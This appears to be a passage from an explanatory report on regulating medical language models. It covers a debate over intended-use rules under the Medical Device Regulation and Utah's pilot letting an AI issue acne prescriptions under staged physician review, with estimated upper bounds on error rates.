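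The disagreement over language models adapted to medicine is largely about who should anticipate new uses. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* (Smith and Price, 2025) responds to a proposal by Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a maker chooses an intended use, reduces the risks of that use and then monitors the product. Onitiu and colleagues think this fails for language models because a user can create a new purpose by typing a different prompt. They want makers to start from the tasks people can reasonably be expected to try, and to assess the risks of those tasks.

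Smith and Price accept that language models make it harder to distinguish what a product can do from what it is for. But they point out that regulators have long dealt with off-label use of drugs and devices, and they doubt that makers can predict every use in advance. They would rely more on monitoring after release, much of it by hospitals, which can see how doctors actually use a model.

Both arguments have some merit. Makers can easily foresee that users of a medical chatbot will ask about treatment after asking about a diagnosis, so requiring them to test for that seems reasonable. But hospitals will combine the chatbot with their own procedures in ways that makers can't always predict. Neither approach works well for the Swedish doctors, because they used a general chatbot on private devices that their hospitals could not monitor.

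### An AI authorised to prescribe

Utah has instead allowed an AI to make a particular treatment decision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that since 5 October, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company says is a first in the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

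Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after patient 500 they check a weekly sample.

The short list limits the harm a wrong choice can do, and physicians review the prescriptions rather than the accuracy of a diagnosis. Their reviews can still miss rare errors. If they found no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every serious error and that later patients are similar.

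Physicians' agreement also does not show that the prescriptions work. Showing that would require records of whether patients' acne improved and whether they had side effects. The staged review can at least catch many bad prescriptions while few patients are affected, and it gives Utah a record of treatment decisions, which a test of diagnosis would not provide.
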